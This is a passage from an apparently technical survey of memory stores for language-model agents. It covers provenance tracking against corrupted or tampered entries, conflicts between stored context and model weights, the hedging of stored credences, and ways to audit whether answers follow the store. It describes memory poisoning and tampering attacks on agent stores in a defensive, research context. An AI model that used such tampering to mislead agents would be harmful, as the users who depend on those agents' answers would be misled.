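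The researchers tested MemTX on 90 cases they had built, 60 of which contained a trap, such as a corrupted tool result or an outdated entry. MemTX did best with four of five language models. The exception was the strongest model, GPT-5.5, with which MemTX succeeded in 75.6% of cases and the best rival in 77.8%. In 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX was the only method that never let an agent act irreversibly on a wrong value with any of the models. Since the researchers built the cases around the failures that MemTX should prevent, its failures are more informative than its successes. In one group of harder cases, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without stating where it came from, and MemTX and all eight rivals failed every time. In another, MemTX rejected an outdated entry but no longer counted it as late when the agent submitted it again.

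*MemTxn* (2026), a similar proposal, ties each write to a passage in its source. This should make unsupported entries easier to detect, but the supporting passage can itself be false or copied.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to track derivation without relying on the agent to declare it. Whenever the agent writes an entry, the program treats the entries that the agent has just retrieved as possible parents and gives each a weight w between 0 and 1 for its influence. Each entry also has a risk level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content. A derived entry c gets

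risk(c) = the highest risk(p) among its parents p with w > τ

where τ is a threshold set by the designer. A summary based on a user's message and an unknown website therefore inherits the website's risk level. The agent can still read the summary, but a separate check stops it from using the summary to justify a sensitive action. For example, the recipient of a bank transfer may come from a trusted bill but not from an external to-do list. This is the kind of tracking that Singh's limit needs when content passes through a trusted tool.

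Each writer also signs its entries, and a log makes later alterations detectable. Wang and colleagues' survey of provenance found that few agent systems report such protection. A signature shows only who wrote an entry. In a scripted test without a real language model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of tampering, while the complete MemLineage stopped all three. In six banking tasks with a real model that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, tampering succeeded six times with signatures alone and never with MemLineage.

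These guarantees depend on the weights. If they start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewriting, a threshold of 0.3 keeps the warning through four steps and loses it at the fifth, where the weight is 0.22. An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted by default, although a designer can reverse this and accept more false alarms. The simplest setting gives every text in the context a weight of 1, so it can't lose a warning in this way. But with that setting, an assistant that reads the web every day would soon mark most of its summaries as untrusted, including those that depend only on what its user said.

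## Reading from the store: when the generator does not follow it

Even when every entry in a store is correct, the generator can write something else, because its parameters also encode information about many of the same facts. If the store gives 2011 for the footbridge and the generator learned 2013 in training, both dates affect the probability of the next token, and the generator may write either one.

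### When the context contradicts the weights

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records and similar facts, along with documents in which they had changed the answer. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model adopted the document's answer 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. Models were more likely to do this when their own answer had a low token probability and less likely when the document's answer was far from the truth. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation (the correct figure is 30). It answered 45 mg when the document gave 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 300. A small error in a store is therefore more likely to reach the user than a large one.

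Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models on 450 questions, placing one false sentence before each, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". In another version, the model answered first and saw the false sentence afterwards. A third version used 100 of the questions and added a warning that the document might contain errors, with an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" refer to how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

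| Model | Sentence first, obscure | Sentence first, famous | Model answers first, obscure | Model answers first, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
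| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. These figures overstate how often the false sentence replaced a correct answer, because the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without it. Still, they suggest that one instruction in the prompt lets a designer largely decide whether a model follows the document or its own knowledge.

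Instructions worked less well in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which used longer passages, many from real documents. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if the passage made a plausible case for another answer. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if the passage agreed with what the model had learned. A model can probably disregard a bare sentence with a warning attached more easily than a well-argued page.

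Other details of the prompt can matter as much as the instruction. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to answer more often with the capital they had learned. Rewording the question changed how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93%, but similar passages lowered the share in some other model families. Fine-tuning made the Ministral models give learned answers more often in one version and less often in another. A developer who replaces the generator but keeps the store therefore has to measure again how often the output follows the store.

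### What a rule for conflicts would need

In May 2024, Google's search engine displayed advice to put glue in pizza sauce, taken from a joke in an online forum. A system that always follows its store will repeat such errors, but editing the store can't correct a system that always uses what is in its weights instead.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested both policies by asking the same questions with right and wrong facts in the context. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, counting a refusal as zero. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, methods that mostly follow the context scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that start from the weights avoided that loss but scored only 40 and 1 when the context was right. Without any context,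 the model gave about as many wrong answers as right ones.

If a share π of contexts is right, any rule that ignores π has the average score

S(π) = π · S(right contexts) + (1 − π) · S(wrong contexts)

A rule that scores 70 when the context is right and −65 when it is wrong breaks even when 48% of contexts are right. Below that share, refusing every question would be better. The best rule depends on π, so a designer can't choose one without knowing how good the store is.

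Comparing credences seems more promising. If the store and the generator started from the same odds and then used separate evidence, a program can combine them:

combined odds = store's odds × generator's odds / starting odds

For the footbridge, the store's odds in favour of 2011 are 6:1. Suppose the generator gives 2013 a credence of 0.7, so that its odds for 2011 are 3:7. With even starting odds, multiplying the two gives 18:7, a credence of 0.72 in 2011. But if the generator learned 2013 from the same blog, its answer adds no evidence, and the credence in 2011 should stay at the store's 0.86.

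The formula divides by the starting odds because both credences already include them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that multiplying the two odds without this division counts the starting odds twice. Suppose a claim starts at 0.3, and the store and the generator each raise it to 0.5 using separate evidence. The combined credence should be 0.7, but without the division it would be 0.5.

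*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists some earlier methods that compare the confidence in each source, sometimes after calibrating it. But good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration when the sources conflict. Suppose the store and the generator are each right on 90% of the claims to which they give 0.9 confidence. When they give 0.9 confidence to different answers, at most one can be right, so at least one source is right in no more than half of these cases. A program needs an estimate of how often each source is right in such conflicts, and it can get one only from disagreements that somebody has settled.

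The size of the disagreement between the generator and the context is a poor guide to whether the generator is right. A method called AdaCAD compares the generator's next-token probabilities with and without the context, and pushes the answer towards the context more strongly when they differ more. Pham Van and Tran tested a Llama model with wrong contexts and found that the average push was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer by itself, wrong contexts led it to answer wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% when it simply read the context.

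Their own system asks the generator six times for short notes on what it knows about the facts in the context. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and another program, the selector, assigns each possible answer a probability P. The selector learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right (π₀ = 0.25). For an answer taken from the context, it adjusts P to the share of right contexts that the user expects:

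logit P_new = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

If P is 0.4 and the user expects 75% of contexts to be right, P rises to 0.86. The selector then gives the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

This system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best rivals. It did worse on data unlike its training data. On *ClashEval*, the Llama version gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the generator had little knowledge, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the same model simply reading the context. A store that keeps a calibrated credence for each entry might do better, because the program could use that number instead of one π for every context.

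### The belief-action gap

A generator can also have the right information and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this by recording 3,194 moves in 200 games on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent has to collect a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, chooses each move and can reason first. It receives the whole grid as text at each step, so the agent can't fail because it has missed an observation.

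They estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the activations before and after the model reasoned. They also asked the model direct questions about the same grid in separate runs, such as whether the cell on the left was a wall.

To judge whether a move fits a belief, they needed to know which states the model preferred. They inferred this from its moves, by fitting a value g to each state so that moves to higher-valued states were more probable. For a chosen move a, the belief-action gap is

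R = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

Here E is the average over the positions, keys and doors that are possible according to the probes. R is zero if no other move would have been better, given the decoded belief and the inferred preferences.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In the fitted formula, a difference of 0.467 means that the better of two moves should be about 1.6 times as probable as the other, and 0.268 means about 1.3 times. Wrong beliefs don't explain the gap, because in the 2,465 cases where every probe was right it was slightly larger, at 0.514 without reasoning and 0.288 after. Reasoning also didn't reduce the gap by making the decoded belief more precise. In states the probes had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and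 13.1% after.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred preferences predict moves poorly. They predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning in new states and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in g. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

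A control experiment on a different grid gives clearer evidence that the network contained information about the best move but the model often made a different one. A formula fitted to the activations predicted the best move 96.0% of the time, while another formula of the same kind predicted the model's actual move only 45.4% of the time.

The model's answers to direct questions support the same conclusion. In three cases where the agent tried to walk into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases from known failures, and a question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it moved. But they also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned and found that it changed 682 times. Only 14 of these changes coincided with any answer about the current state changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

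Adding text to the model's reasoning changed its move much more often than editing its activations did. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70% at that point, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 95% or more. Steering the activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random change of equal size, even though a probe at the same place could predict fairly well how decided the model was.

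So information can be recoverable from a system without determining what the system does. A store has the advantage that its entries reach the generator as text, but a sentence the generator writes later can override an entry as easily as the added sentence overrode the model's first choice.

### From 0.7 to "is"

If a store records a claim with a confidence of 0.7 and the generator states the claim as true, it has left out the uncertainty. In the earlier studies of stated confidence, the model had to estimate the confidence itself. Here the store supplies it, so the generator only has to preserve it.

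Pham Van and Tran provide some evidence that generators respond to hedges in their input. Their program attaches a verbal hedge to each note before the generator reads it. When they presented every note as equally certain, the system's score fell by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama. The comparison tests whether the hedges improve the final answer, but not whether that answer is suitably hedged.

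Their hedges also deliberately depart from the probabilities. For a note with probability p, the program words its confidence c according to

logit c = logit p + log(U/λ)

where U is how useful the note would be if true and λ is the penalty for a false one. With their settings, the program words a note with an even chance of being true as if its probability were 2/3 if it would settle the question, and as if it were 0.2 if it is only a side issue. This may be a good way to influence another model, but it would mislead a person who took the hedge as a probability.

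When the reader is a person, a program could choose the hedging word instead of the generator, using a fixed table that assigns, for example, "probably" to credences between 0.6 and 0.8. But different readers take such words to mean different probabilities, and "probably" doesn't show whether the credence rests on two reports or two hundred. The generator can also drop the word when it works the sentence into a paragraph. A developer can test for this by collecting answers based on entries near 0.7 and counting those without a hedge. If the entries are calibrated, about 30% of the unhedged answers are false.

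### Four remedies and one medicine

Suppose a store gives a credence of 0.6 that medicine A interacts dangerously with medicine B, but the generator learned from older texts that the two are safe together. A user asks whether to take both tonight. A good answer would be that the medicines probably interact, that the evidence is unsettled, and that the user should ask a pharmacist first.

*Hiding everything but the store's output.* The program gives the generator only the question and the entry, and tells it to use nothing else. Chattopadhayay and Halder do this in their engine. In this case, hiding the conversation could remove an earlier remark that the user has kidney disease, if the store has no place for it. The program also can't hide the generator's weights, which hold some facts even in models trained to look facts up. The generator would probably mention the interaction, since the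 newer models almost always followed a document when told to use only that document. It could still drop the 0.6 and write "A interacts with B", and if the entry is wrong, nothing else in the prompt can correct it.

*Training the generator to follow the store.* A developer fine-tunes the generator on examples in which the answer follows the entry. The examples would have to include uncertain entries with suitably hedged answers, or the generator would state the interaction as flatly as the lookup models state a doubtful date. Each new generator would need the same training, and a trained model would also follow a tampered entry. Pham Van and Tran tested TCR, which trains a preference between the context and the weights. Llama scored 17.0 overall with this training and 27.5 without it. But only a quarter of their contexts were simply right, and a well-kept store should be right far more often.

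*Checking the answer afterwards.* If the generator writes "Yes, A and B are safe together", a second program finds the claim, looks up the interaction in the store and sends the answer back, because the store gives that claim a credence of only 0.4. This leaves the generator free to use the whole conversation, but adds a step for each answer. The program must also recognise the claim even when it is only implied. "Take both with breakfast", for example, implies that the medicines are safe together without mentioning an interaction.

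If the checker is a language model, its own knowledge can interfere with its grading. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference and compared its grades with people's on 50 examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person and 0.90 between people. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The answer followed the passage and matched the reference, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. The advice was indeed harmful, but the task was to grade the answer against the reference. A checker that had learned that A and B are safe could make a similar mistake and approve the generator's answer.

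A program can use the store to block any claim whose credence is below a threshold. Suppose the credence that drugs A and B interact is between 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 blocks both "A interacts with B" and "A and B are safe together", and a user who receives no answer may take both drugs. A threshold of 0.5, which Pham Van and Tran use, lets through the statement that they interact, with no mention of the uncertainty. Their threshold is right when a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. In their tests, refusing to answer below it always scored higher than answering every question, by 3.0 to 5.9 points on their own data.

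With the medicines, one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If a missed interaction is fifty times as bad as a needless call to a pharmacist, the program should recommend the call whenever the credence in an interaction is above 1/51, or about 2%. A veto therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of mistake and a prepared message for when it blocks an answer.

The safest arrangement for this case seems to be one where a program writes the warning from the stored number, the generator writes the rest of the reply, and a check catches anything that contradicts the warning. This works because somebody knew in advance that interactions between medicines matter. An assistant that answers questions about everything would need such rules for far more subjects than anyone could cover.

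### What an auditor can learn

Chattopadhayay and Halder present their design as auditable because an operator can see the full belief state at every decision. This lets the operator check the belief, but not whether it caused the action. In the medicine case, an auditor could open the store and find a sensible credence, good sources and a complete log of updates, while users were reading in the generator's answers that the combination was safe. A store that looks sound might even make things worse if the organisation relied on it and read fewer of the answers.

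The best reply is that a readable store lets a program detect this kind of failure by comparing the credence in the log with the answer given. That comparison is impossible when the only record of the belief is in the weights. Some systems look for conflicts before answering. *ERA* (2026) computes a score that is high when the generator's own belief strongly supports an answer and the retrieved evidence strongly refutes it, or the reverse.

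However, an answer that agrees with the store may not have come from it. If the store and the weights both contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the generator will write "Paris" whether or not it uses the store. To find out, a tester has to change the entry and see whether the answer changes. For the medicines, the tester could ask the same question using copies of the store with credences of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.95. If the answer changes correctly for each of 300 randomly chosen changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the generator ignores fewer than about 1% of such changes. This holds only for the kinds of question and prompt tested, and Fouilhé and colleagues' plant-cell passage shows that a small difference can change the result.

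Such tests can't cover claims that have no entry in the store. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the generator or the store is wrong, so someone still has to check the sources. If the generator produces text saying the medicines are safe together, and the store holds an interaction between them with a confidence of 0.6, the generator may be repeating outdated advice, or the store may have counted one mistaken report several times.
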